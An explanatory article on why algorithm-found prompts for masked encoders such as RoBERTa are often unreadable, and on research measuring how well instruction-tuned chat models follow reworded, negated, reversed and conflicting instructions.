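# Why prompts found for small encoder models are often unreadable, and how instruction-following chat models differ

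## Masked encoders, chat models and prompts

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on its input text. A prompt is text added to this input to steer the output without changing the weights. With suitable prompts, the same model can sort reviews, label news stories or rewrite a sentence in another style.

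Suitable prompts differ greatly between models. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPROMPT*, used an algorithm to search for short prompts that would help RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, sort news stories by topic. One that helped was "imentariesariesaryary". This is a nonsense prompt, which changes the model's output in a useful way but has no meaning that a human reader can state. Someone who wants a present-day chat model to do the same job can use a readable prompt, meaning one in fluent language, such as "Does this story belong under world, sports, business or technology?", and get one of the four words back.

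### How an encoder fills a blank

Both kinds of model process text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. A separate program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these units. RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, derived from a statistical analysis of its training text. The smallest tokens are single bytes, so the tokenizer can encode any string, including strings that no person would write. For example, "imentariesariesaryary" looks like five fragments ("iment", "aries", "aries", "ary", "ary"), and RoBERTa can process it just as it can process five ordinary words.

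Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents it inside the model. In RoBERTa-large, the bigger version of the model, each embedding has 1,024 numbers. The vocabulary's embedding table holds about 51 million numbers, roughly a seventh of the model's 355 million parameters, or weights. Training sets the embeddings along with the other weights, and tokens that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up with similar embeddings. The model looks up the embedding of each token in the input, adds information about its position, and passes the resulting vectors through 24 layers. Every layer recomputes the vector at each position using the vectors at the other positions, so by the last layer each vector depends on the whole text.

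RoBERTa is an encoder, a model that reads a whole text at once and learns by filling in masked words. Liu and colleagues took its training method from an earlier encoder, BERT. The method picks 15 percent of the tokens in a passage at random, then replaces 80 percent of these with a special mask token, swaps 10 percent for random tokens and leaves 10 percent unchanged. The model predicts the original token at each picked position, and training adjusts its weights to give the correct token a higher probability. RoBERTa was trained this way on 160 gigabytes of English books, encyclopedia articles, news and web pages, in passages of at most 512 tokens. Some of that text no doubt contains instructions, but training rewards the model only for predicting the original tokens, not for following the instructions.

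The usual way to turn an encoder into a classifier is to attach a new output layer and train it, generally together with the rest of the weights, on labelled examples. Prompting leaves the weights alone and restates the task as a blank to fill. Deng and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "food is delicious", which the model has to classify as positive or negative. Their template puts the input first, then the prompt, then the mask token. With "It was" as the prompt, and a line standing for the mask token, the model receives:

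> food is delicious It was \_\_\_\_

The 24 layers produce a vector at the blank. From this vector the model computes a score *s* for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

> P(*w*) = exp(*s*<sub>*w*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*v*</sub> exp(*s*<sub>*v*</sub>)

Here *w* is the token in question and the sum runs over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary. The experimenter chooses a label word for each class beforehand, and that word's predicted probability stands for the class. Deng and colleagues use "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. Suppose the model gives "great" a probability of 0.12 and "terrible" 0.01. The classifier ignores the other 0.87, which is spread over "good", "cheap" and every other token in the vocabulary. Since 0.12 is more than 0.01, the classifier answers "positive".

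Now suppose a different prompt in the same place gives "great" a probability of 0.002 and "terrible" a probability of 0.003. The answer changes to "negative", even though the review is the same. A prompt is good by this measure if it makes the right label word more likely than the other on as many inputs as possible. Both words can still be unlikely, and the prompt doesn't have to make sense.

The same scheme works for other tasks. For five grades of sentiment, Deng and colleagues use "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great". For news topics, the blank comes first, then the prompt, then the story, and the label words are "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Tech". An encoder can handle a blank at the front because it uses the text on both sides. Each label word has to be a single token, which is awkward for classes that no single token describes. For such classes, Clavié, Cooper and Warner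 (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, explain that one can list the options in the input and use the letters "A", "B", "C" and "D" as their labels.

### Decoders, instruction tuning and chat models

A decoder learns to predict the next token from the tokens before it. GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, is the decoder that turns up most often in research on search-found prompts, and Deng and colleagues used versions of it with between 82 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Decoders have tokens, embeddings and layers just as encoders do. The difference is that the vector at each position depends only on that position and the ones before it, never on what follows. Multiplying the successive predictions together gives the probability of a whole text of *n* tokens:

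> P(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>) = P(*x*<sub>1</sub>) × P(*x*<sub>2</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(*x*<sub>*n*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

Classifying "food is delicious" with a decoder works almost as before. The input is "food is delicious It was", and the experimenter compares the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" as the next token. The news template would not work here with its blank at the front, because a decoder predicts each token only from the text before it, so the blank has to move to the end, after the story.

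A decoder can also write text one token at a time. A program picks a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the input, runs the model again, and repeats until the text is long enough. An encoder normally fills all its blanks in a single pass, which suits one-word answers much better than paragraphs.

At this stage, a decoder only continues text. If the input is a question, a plausible continuation might be the answer, but it might also be another question, since many web documents contain lists of questions. Instruction tuning makes answers more likely by training the model on many tasks that people have written as instructions, together with their answers. Clavié and colleagues describe one large collection, FLAN, which combines hundreds of existing datasets, divides them into thousands of tasks and puts each example into a template. One example is a paragraph in German about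 keyboard shortcuts, followed by the question "Which language is this?" Training raises the probability of the correct answer given everything before it, using the same calculation as ordinary next-token training but on different text. The hope is that a model trained on enough of these tasks will also follow instructions for new ones.

A chat model is a large language model trained further to carry out requests in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current family of them, with weights that anyone can download. All the Gemma 4 models are decoders. Google DeepMind first trains a general model on web documents, code, images and, for some sizes, audio, then instruction-tunes it. Both versions use the same vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, including a few control tokens reserved for formatting conversations. The general version finishes its output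 with an end-of-text marker, while the instruction-tuned version uses an end-of-turn marker. The instruction-tuned models can also write out their reasoning before they answer.

Such a model needs no template or label words for the restaurant example. The user types "Is this review positive or negative? food is delicious", and the model writes "Positive", perhaps with a sentence of explanation. This is still next-token prediction. The model writes "Positive" because, after instruction tuning, that word has a high probability of following the request.

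Chat models are also much bigger than RoBERTa. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, about 87 times as many as RoBERTa-large, and even the smallest has the equivalent of 2.3 billion. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is at the top of the range for downloadable models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), though it uses only about 104 billion at a time. The training of such models also now goes far beyond collections like FLAN. Kimi's own announcement, for example, describes reinforcement learning, in which training rewards the model for successful outputs, across hundreds of domains.

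### Perplexity and soft prompts

Calling one prompt readable and another nonsense is a judgement about human readers. Researchers who want a number instead often use perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens, where *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub> are the probabilities that a decoder gives to each token after the ones before it, the definition is:

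> perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>

If a model assigns the four tokens of "the food was good" probabilities of 1/16, 1/64, 1/4 and 1/16, their product is 1/65,536. The perplexity is the fourth root of 65,536, which is 16. This means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 16 equally likely tokens. For four unrelated fragments, the probabilities might be 1/1,000, 1/10,000, 1/100,000 and 1/10,000, which gives a perplexity of 10,000. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a perplexity of 50,000, and a string can score higher if the model assigns its tokens lower probabilities than uniform guessing would.

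Perplexity is always relative to some model, which need not be the model that the prompt steers. An encoder does not supply the left-to-right probabilities in the formula, so researchers usually compute perplexity with a decoder; Deng and colleagues use GPT-2. Perplexity measures how expected a text is, which is only loosely related to what the text means. A fluent sentence about the weather has low perplexity and would be a readable prompt, but it does not describe the task of sorting film reviews. A terse instruction full of rare technical terms can have fairly high perplexity and still be clear to a specialist.

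A soft prompt is a short series of vectors, each the size of a token embedding. Training tunes these vectors directly, and the model receives them in place of embeddings for real tokens. They need not match any entry in the embedding table, so a soft prompt has no text to read and no perplexity. It is also of little use with any model other than the one it was tuned on.

### Three differences at once

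RoBERTa-large and a chat model such as the largest Gemma 4 differ in at least three ways that could affect which prompts work.

| | RoBERTa-large | Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training objective | Encoder; fills in masked tokens using the text on both sides | Decoder; predicts the next token from earlier ones |
| Size | 355 million parameters | 31 billion parameters |
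| Instruction tuning | None | Yes |

Comparing the nonsense string with the plain question doesn't show whether encoders are insensitive to meaning, whether small models are, or whether instruction tuning is what makes a model respond to what a prompt means. The models differ in architecture, size and instruction tuning all at once, and in other ways too, including training data and vocabulary. The prompts were also produced differently, since an algorithm picked the string for its score and a person wrote the question to be understood.

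The three differences do not have to go together. GPT-2 is a decoder without instruction tuning, and some of its versions are smaller than RoBERTa-large. The general version of Gemma 4 is a large decoder, also without instruction tuning. Clavié and colleagues took ModernBERT-Large, a recent encoder with 395 million parameters, and trained it further on 20 million FLAN examples, masking the one token that holds the answer. The resulting model, ModernBERT-Large-Instruct, is about the size of RoBERTa-large and also fills blanks, but it has had instruction tuning. Researchers can use models like these to change one factor while holding the others roughly steady.

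## Following a prompt and merely being affected by it

Any text added to a model's input shifts its probabilities to some extent. If accuracy rises after someone adds a prompt, the prompt has had an effect, but the model may or may not be doing what the words ask. Following a prompt is a stronger condition, and three tests can define it:

- The output stays the same when someone rewords the prompt and keeps its meaning.
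- The output changes when the meaning changes, in the way that the new meaning calls for.
- Both of these hold on tasks that the model's training did not include.

A model that follows the request "Is this review positive or negative? food is delicious" will answer "positive", and it will give the same answer if the user instead writes "Would you call this review positive or negative?" It will answer "negative" if the user asks for the opposite of the review's sentiment. It will also handle a request it has probably never encountered, such as whether the review would make sense for a hardware shop.

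No single test is enough to show that a model follows its prompt. A model whose output doesn't depend on its prompt passes the paraphrase test perfectly. A model trained on one question thousands of times might respond to it as a fixed cue and do badly with anything new. Following is also a matter of degree, since one model can handle 60 percent of rewordings and another 95 percent.

A prompt can raise accuracy and still fail all three tests, even if it is written in fluent English. The nonsense prompt "imentariesariesaryary" raises accuracy but fails the tests because nobody can reword it or change its meaning, and an algorithm picked it for only one task.

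### Three senses of "interpretable"

People who call a prompt interpretable can mean that its wording is fluent, that it describes the task, or that its meaning causes the model's behaviour. If the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, "Are we justified in saying that…?" describes it, while "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities" is only fluent. A reader can check the first two properties by reading the prompt, but testing the third takes experiments that change the meaning and hold other things fixed. A prompt's meaning can affect the model even if the wording isn't fluent. For example, a chat model may well respond to "sentiment? pos/neg" because of what those fragments mean.

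*What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (Do, Dinh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 150 papers and blog posts on prompting and found that researchers mostly judge prompts by the scores they produce. It proposed also considering 21 properties, such as clarity, politeness and a stated objective. Most of these describe the prompt's wording, and a clear prompt could still score well because of something other than its meaning.

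### Webson and Pavlick's experiment

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested the causal sense directly, using textual entailment. The model reads a premise, such as "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet", and a hypothesis, such as "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq", and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true. The label words were "yes" and "no". Most of the results come from the RTE dataset, on which always answering "yes" scores 52.7 percent.

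They wrote 31 templates before running the main experiments, so that they could not tune the wording to the results. Ten were instructive and described the task to someone who had never seen it. Five were moderately misleading and described a related task, such as deciding whether the hypothesis paraphrases the premise. Five were extremely misleading, such as "Is this a sports news?" and "Is this French?". Five were irrelevant and put an unrelated sentence between premise and hypothesis, such as the one about zoning. The remaining six were null templates, which add no words. Four of the six work only with a masked encoder, because they place the blank somewhere other than the end.

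The models are now dated, but they covered the main types of their time. ALBERT is an encoder with 235 million parameters. T5, an encoder-decoder, came in sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters and had no instruction tuning. T0 is T5 instruction-tuned on more than 60 datasets, none of them about entailment, and T0++ was tuned on even more datasets. GPT-3 is a decoder with 175 billion parameters and no instruction tuning.

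Webson and Pavlick used between 0 and 256 labelled examples. They trained the weights of ALBERT, T5 and both kinds of T0 on these examples, each formatted with the template under test. For GPT-3, they kept the weights fixed and put the examples in the input before the test question. Cost and input limits restricted GPT-3 and the 11-billion-parameter models to 0 or 16 examples. The table gives the median accuracy, in percent, with 16 examples.

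| Template category | ALBERT | T5 (11B) | T0 (11B) | T0++ (11B) | GPT-3 (weights fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 67.0 | 66.8 | 79.4 | 83.2 | 65.3 |
| Moderately misleading | 60.8 | 59.6 | 79.4 | 81.6 | 65.0 |
| Extremely misleading | 63.9 | 59.9 | 74.0 | 80.5 | 61.7 |
| Irrelevant | 67.9 | 64.3 | 79.1 | 82.7 | 61.0 |
| Null | 57.2 | 55.6 | 69.9 | 75.1 | below 50 |

Irrelevant templates did about as well as instructive ones. With 32 examples, ALBERT's median was 72.9 percent for irrelevant templates and 70.2 percent for instructive ones. GPT-3's gap was four points, which is smaller than the spread among the instructive templates. Misleading templates often lowered scores by a few points, but in no consistent order. ALBERT did worse when the template asked about paraphrase, and T0 did worse when it asked about sports or French. Null templates generally did worst, so including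 some words helped.

Part of that help came from punctuation. The irrelevant templates, like the instructive ones, put the hypothesis in quotation marks and ended with a question mark. When Webson and Pavlick removed these marks, ALBERT and T0 did much worse with the irrelevant templates but no worse with the instructive ones.

The label words mattered far more than the templates. Swapping "yes" and "no" in ALBERT's best instructive template, so that "no" stood for entailment, lowered the median by 22.2 points at 32 examples. T0 also learned faster from a misleading template with "yes" and "no" as labels than from an instructive template with "cat" and "dog". So the models were sensitive to the meaning of some words, but not much to the words that stated the task.

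With no examples, every model except the T0 family scored barely above chance. The smaller T0 did no better with instructive templates than with misleading ones. Only T0++ did better with instructive templates than with all four other categories. Its instructive templates scored between 77 and 87 percent, while three of its five irrelevant ones scored about 50. Even so, "Is this grammatically correct?" scored 77.6 percent, slightly more than "Are we justified in saying that…?" at 77.3. Every sentence in the dataset is grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would always say "yes" and score 52.7 percent.

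On the other hand, T0++ scored 48.4 percent with "Is this French?", close to the 47.3 percent a model would get by following the prompt and always answering "no". This is consistent with T0++ following the question about French but still doing entailment when asked about grammar, although the low score alone can't rule out other explanations.

### Labelled examples can teach the task by themselves

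One objection to the results with examples is that the model can learn the task from the labels alone, because the template stays the same while the sentences and labels vary. Equal accuracy afterwards shows that the model didn't need the instruction, but it might still have been able to use it.

Webson and Pavlick reply that a model which ignored its prompt would do equally well with every category, and theirs did not. But this shows only that the text has an effect. Their better argument is that someone who understands an instruction needs fewer examples, so if a model understood its prompts, instructive templates should outperform irrelevant ones when examples are few. With four examples, ALBERT's median was 58.3 percent for instructive templates and 63.0 percent for irrelevant ones. This is weak evidence against the objection, since ALBERT could hardly do the task at all with so few examples.

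*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023), a later study from the same group, strengthens the objection. In a small pilot, students answered 32 entailment items in a row under one fixed instruction. When the instruction asked about paraphrase but the feedback rewarded entailment, a student soon worked out the real task and did that instead. Because people also drop an instruction when the labels contradict it, the results with examples can't show that models treat instructions differently from people. Evidence for a difference must come mostly from the results without examples.

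The main experiment in Webson and colleagues included no examples. About 500 online workers each answered one test question, with no feedback. For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose sentences for which the question as asked and the entailment question had opposite answers, so a single "yes" or "no" showed which question a person had answered. People mostly answered the question as asked. T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, mostly answered the entailment question regardless of the instruction, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 was closer to people but erratic. When the instruction asked whether one sentence had the same meaning as another, GPT-4 answered the entailment question every time, while people never did.

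When an irrelevant remark about Middle English grammar replaced the instruction, however, people did the entailment task 79 percent of the time, T0++ 83 percent and GPT-4 75 percent. Both people and models seem to default to entailment when given two sentences and a question mark. The most striking finding of 2021, that irrelevant templates work, is therefore poor evidence that models fail to follow instructions. Misleading templates are better evidence because they give the model an instruction and it does something else.

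### Changed and negated instructions in current models

Researchers now run the same kind of test on chat models with much clearer instructions. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, took five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models, all decoders from one family, and asked each one to do a familiar task and then a reversed version. The model had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a sum. They measured how often the model gave the ordinary answer anyway, counting only items that it could solve:

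> failure rate = (items with the ordinary answer under both instructions) / (items with the ordinary answer under the ordinary instruction)

If a model solves 90 items normally but gives the same answer to 9 of them when told to reverse its answers, its failure rate is 10 percent. The table shows percentages averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

| Qwen3.5 size | Reading test, choose a wrong option (RACE-Middle) | Film reviews, give the opposite (Rotten Tomatoes) | Sums, double the answer (MultiArith) |
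|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 95.7 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4B | 80.7 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9B | 25.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27B | 4.2 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

The smallest model solves 70 percent of the reading questions but almost never gets one wrong when asked to. The largest usually does as asked, giving the right answer only 4.2 percent of the time. Random guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so the model must be identifying the right answer and avoiding it. The 9B model's 25.1 percent is no better than guessing. The sums don't follow the same trend. The 27B model solves 97 percent of them but, when asked to double the result, leaves out the doubling more often than the 9B model does. Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' written reasoning and asked for only the answer, which probably makes a two-step request such as doubling harder than in ordinary use.

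Wording mattered a lot in the middle of the range. On sentences from financial news, the 9B model's failure rate averaged 57.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points across the three wordings. A spread that large is only possible if at least one wording worked nearly every time and at least one failed on most items.

A smaller change in meaning, such as adding a negation, causes models more trouble. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", which any city except Madrid would answer correctly. Among the questions each model had first answered correctly, the negation changed the answer 48.0 percent of the time for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 60.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude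 Sonnet 5, and 62.6 percent for Gemma 3 27B, the best of the eight models. In the remaining cases, the model gave the same answer to both versions of the question.

Some of these failures may be reasonable, because the questions are odd and a helpful reader might take the "not" for a slip. But the pattern of errors suggests another cause as well. The models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it, although knowing the answer ought to make it easier to avoid. Yoon and colleagues looked inside several open models and found that the negation weakens the components that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that promote a stock alternative, such as "Paris". The model still gives the original answer if its support is strong enough. In Gemma 3 12B, subtracting the average internal change that negation produces restored the original answer in up to 48.6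 percent of the cases where negation had worked. This is fairly direct evidence that "not" acts through its meaning, but that its effect is often too weak to change the answer.

### Rewordings

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the paraphrase test to requests that a program can check. They gave chat models 100 short tasks with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words and stated the requirement in several ways. The main comparison covered eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The results came from two runs, in which the plain wording scored about the same.

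| Wording (*N* is the required number) | Replies of exactly *N* words |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly *N* words. | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly *N* words. | 50.1% |
| Do not use more or fewer than *N* words. | 39.0% |
| Your answer should have no length other than *N* words. | 36.9% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than *N*. | 28.9% |
| Use no word count except *N*. | 18.7% |

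Lack of skill explains part of this, since language models are poor at counting words and fail half the time even with the plain wording. But every row requires the same skill, and the sentences mean the same thing to human readers. All five people who judged the wordings agreed that the "no length other than" version requires exactly *N* words, yet the models scored 12 points lower with it.

Negative phrasing is only part of the explanation. For nine of the models, Zhan and colleagues also tried an affirmative sentence with the number at the end ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly *N*"), and compliance fell from 54.9 to 36.7 percent. When they asked instead for an answer in a strict data format, the "avoid" wording did best. The effects also differ between models. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain wording and fifth with "Use no word count except *N*", so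 a benchmark that uses one wording partly measures how well each model responds to that wording.

### Conflicting instructions

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on pairs of incompatible instructions, such as "name every field in camelCase" and the same request for another style. When both instructions were in one message, 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either one followed the first, depending on the model. When they were in separate messages, only 23 to 63 percent did. The wording was the same in both cases, so the layout of the input decided many of these conflicts.

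Breaking a tie by position is defensible, because the meaning of two equal requests doesn't settle which should win. Laddha and colleagues therefore also tagged the instructions with priority numbers and stated that the lower number wins. Without written reasoning, Qwen3.5-0.8B followed this rule about 51 percent of the time and Qwen3.5-27B about 94 percent.

Chat models also accept a system message, where the company deploying the model can put instructions that are supposed to take priority over the user's. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) measures the effect of using the system message by comparing a conflict between system message and user message with the same conflict inside one user message. In the largest Gemma 4 model, using the system message raised the share of replies that followed the system instruction by 45 percentage points. It made practically no difference in the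 smallest Gemma 4 model or in Gemma 3 27B, whose chat format has no separate system role and merges that text into the user's message.

Models seldom mention a conflict. In experiments by Laddha and colleagues, at most 2.92 percent of the replies that picked a side flagged the problem or hedged. At least in the stronger models, this is not mainly because they fail to notice it. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether an instruction contained contradictory requirements, such as exactly five sentences and at least ten. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3 percent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. When simply told to carry out such instructions, it alerted the user in 45 percent of cases. GPT-4o, which was also good at detection, went ahead without mentioning the conflict in 97.5 percent.

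### Unfamiliar requests

The new-task test is the hardest to apply to chat models, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. Webson and Pavlick left OpenAI's early instruction-tuned models out of their experiment for this reason, and the contents of training data are no easier to check today. Researchers can instead choose requests that conflict with what training usually rewards. The reversed tasks given to the Qwen models are one example. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) reports that models often fail at another, an instruction to strictly avoid bullet points.

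Instructions about a model's written reasoning may be the clearest case, since users normally give instructions about the answer. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested six reasoning models with instructions such as using a particular language or output format. On average, the models followed them in 57.3 percent of their final answers and 15.6 percent of their reasoning. None ever wrote its reasoning in capitals when asked.

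## How search finds prompts for RoBERTa, and how well they work

To search for a prompt automatically, a researcher needs a model with fixed weights, a task with some labelled examples, and a score for each candidate. Suppose the prompt has *T* tokens, all from a vocabulary *V*. The problem is then to

> maximise *R*(*z*) over all prompts *z* in *V*<sup>*T*</sup>

where *R* is the score, for example the model's accuracy on the labelled examples with prompt *z* in the template. *V*<sup>*T*</sup> contains every possible sequence of *T* tokens. RoBERTa's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion prompts of two tokens and about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> prompts of five. A computer that tested a thousand prompts a second would need a month for the first set and roughly ten trillion years for the second.

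Training can adjust the numbers in a soft prompt a little at a time and keep the changes that help. Tokens don't allow small adjustments, because the vocabulary contains nothing halfway between "film" and "Clone". AutoPrompt and RLPrompt deal with this in different ways, but both are token-level searches, which pick or swap single tokens by score and have no built-in preference for readable text.

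### AutoPrompt

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, adapted a method that Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) had developed in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* to find short strings that make models give wrong answers. AutoPrompt looks for strings that produce right answers instead. Its sentiment template puts the review first, then several prompt tokens, then the blank. The prompt tokens are the same for every review, and they all start out as mask tokens. The search then repeats these steps:

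1. It runs the model on a batch of labelled examples and computes the gradient at one prompt position. The gradient has one number for each number in the embedding there, and it gives the rate at which the log-probability of the right class changes as that number changes.
2. It uses the gradient to estimate the effect of putting each token in the vocabulary at that position.
3. It shortlists the tokens with the highest estimates, either 10 or 100 of them in the sentiment experiments.
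4. It runs the model with each shortlisted token in place, on a separate batch of examples, and keeps the best.

After each round, the program also tests the current prompt on held-out examples. When the search ends, it returns the prompt that did best on them.

The estimate in the second step is a first-order approximation, which treats the log-probability as if it changed along a straight line. If *e* is the embedding of the current token, *w* that of a candidate and *g* the gradient, then

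> estimated change = (*w* − *e*) · *g*

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Because *e* · *g* is the same for every candidate, ranking the candidates requires only *w* · *g*.

Suppose each embedding had two numbers instead of RoBERTa's 1,024. Let the current token's embedding be (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient be (2, −1), so raising the first number helps and raising the second hurts. For the current token, *e* · *g* = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

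| Candidate | Embedding *w* | *w* · *g* | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | (0.9, 0.6) | 1.2 | +0.9 |
| film | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| dialogue | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| was | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.7 | −1.0 |

With a shortlist of two, the search tests "Clone" and "film" in the model. Suppose "Clone" actually raises the log-probability by 0.1 and "film" raises it by 0.4. The search keeps "film", which multiplies the probability of the right class by about 1.5. The estimates had ranked "Clone" above "film". Such errors can easily happen because the gradient is only accurate for small changes, and a swap is a large one.

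Trying every token at one position would take about 50,000 runs of the model. The approximation lets AutoPrompt use one run with a gradient and then 10 or 100 ordinary ones instead. Even so, the sentiment experiments took two days on eight graphics processors, partly because Shin and colleagues tried several prompt lengths and shortlist sizes.

On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, the best prompt AutoPrompt found for RoBERTa-large was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". AutoPrompt reached 91.4 percent accuracy on the test set, compared with 85.2 percent for "this movie was", a prompt Shin and colleagues wrote beforehand. Training RoBERTa's weights on the task gives 96.7 percent.

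The prompt may not explain all of this gain, because AutoPrompt also chooses the label words. It trains a simple classifier on RoBERTa's vector at the blank, then picks the tokens that best match each class according to that classifier. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of several such tokens, including "marvelous" and "philanthrop" for positive and "worse" and "incompetence" for negative. The manual prompt had only "fantastic" and "terrible". Using three label words per class instead of one raised RoBERTa's accuracy on held-out data by about ten points, more than AutoPrompt's six-point lead over the manual prompt. With one label word per class, AutoPrompt might therefore not have beaten the manual prompt.

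Results on other tasks were mixed. On a version of the SICK-E entailment dataset with three equally common answers, RoBERTa reached 69.3 percent accuracy with AutoPrompt's prompts, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. But in preliminary tests on RTE, the dataset that Webson and Pavlick used, neither manual prompts nor prompts found by search did much better than chance.

Shin and colleagues also searched for a prompt to retrieve each kind of fact. To get the developer of a product from RoBERTa, the search put "1987 floppy simulator users sued" between the product's name and the blank. The model's top choice was then correct 69.6 percent of the time. The search did worse when the relation was easy to put into words. For BERT, the plain phrase "is the capital of" scored 81.1 percent, compared with 63.3 percent for the prompt AutoPrompt found.

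### RLPrompt

RLPrompt, the method of Deng and colleagues, searches for prompts with reinforcement learning and does not need RoBERTa's gradients. A second model generates prompts, RoBERTa's predictions with each prompt determine a reward, and training makes the second model more likely to generate prompts that earn high rewards. This second model is distilGPT-2, a decoder with 82 million parameters. Deng and colleagues keep its weights fixed and train only an added layer, with 3.1 million parameters, just before the step that turns the model's final vector into token probabilities.

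The program starts from the word "classification" and builds a prompt one token at a time, sampling each token from the 256 most probable. Once the prompt has *T* tokens, the program puts it in the template, runs RoBERTa on all the training examples and averages the rewards.

Since the reward comes only after the last token, the program also has to judge the tokens before it. Choi, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable*, set out how this works. For each possible next token, the small layer produces a value *Q*, which estimates the reward the finished prompt will get if that token comes next. The program then picks tokens with probabilities given by

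> P(token) ∝ exp(*Q* / α)

where α controls how much the search experiments. If α is 0.5, a token with a value of 1.0 is about 2.7 times as likely as one with a value of 0.5. If α is 0.1, it is about 150 times as likely. Training moves the value of the last token towards the actual reward. It moves the value of each earlier token towards a figure computed from the values of the choices that follow it, so that information about the reward gradually passes back to the start of the prompt.

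One weakness is that distilGPT-2's vector has only 768 numbers, from which the output step has to produce values for some 50,000 tokens. Choi and colleagues argue that this makes large errors inevitable, and that they fall mostly on unlikely tokens, which the search then tries too often.

To find five-token prompts, Deng and colleagues trained the layer for 12,000 steps, trying 16 prompts per step. They therefore tried at most 192,000 different prompts out of the 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> possible ones. With RoBERTa-large, a run took about four hours on one graphics processor. Afterwards, they discarded the layer and kept the text of the prompt.

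### A reward that blocks one-sided prompts

An obvious reward would be the probability of the correct label word. The trouble is that a prompt can earn a high reward by making one label word very probable whatever the input. Suppose there is one positive review and one negative review, and consider two prompts:

- Prompt A gives "great" a probability of 0.90 and "terrible" 0.02 on both reviews.
- Prompt B gives the correct word 0.12 and the wrong word 0.01 on each review.

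Prompt A gives the correct word an average probability of 0.46 and prompt B gives it 0.12, so the search would choose A, even though A is right half the time and B is always right.

Deng and colleagues instead use the gap between the label words:

> gap = P(correct label word) − P(most probable other label word)

The gap is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The reward is the gap multiplied by 200 if positive and by 180 if negative, and it is called piecewise because the rule changes at zero. Prompt A now gets 0.88 × 200 = 176 on the positive review and −0.88 × 180 = −158.4 on the negative one, an average of 8.8. Prompt B gets 0.11 × 200 = 22 on both reviews, so its average is higher.

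In this example, prompt A loses because of the subtraction. With equal multipliers, A would average exactly zero, so the extra weight on correct predictions raises its average slightly. But in a test with a smaller RoBERTa, Deng and colleagues found that the search produced strong prompts more consistently with the piecewise rule than without it.

### Editing a human instruction

A search can also start from an instruction that a person wrote. *GrIPS* (Prasad, Hase and colleagues, 2022) splits the instruction into phrases and edits them at random. An edit can delete a phrase, swap two phrases, paraphrase one or restore a deleted one. Each round produces five edited versions, and the best replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. The default search runs for at most ten rounds, so it tests no more than 50 edited versions.

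The score is accuracy, with every class weighted equally, plus ten times the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy is higher when the predictions are spread more evenly over the classes, so this term also discourages prompts that favor one label. A prompt that always produces the same label has zero entropy and gets no bonus.

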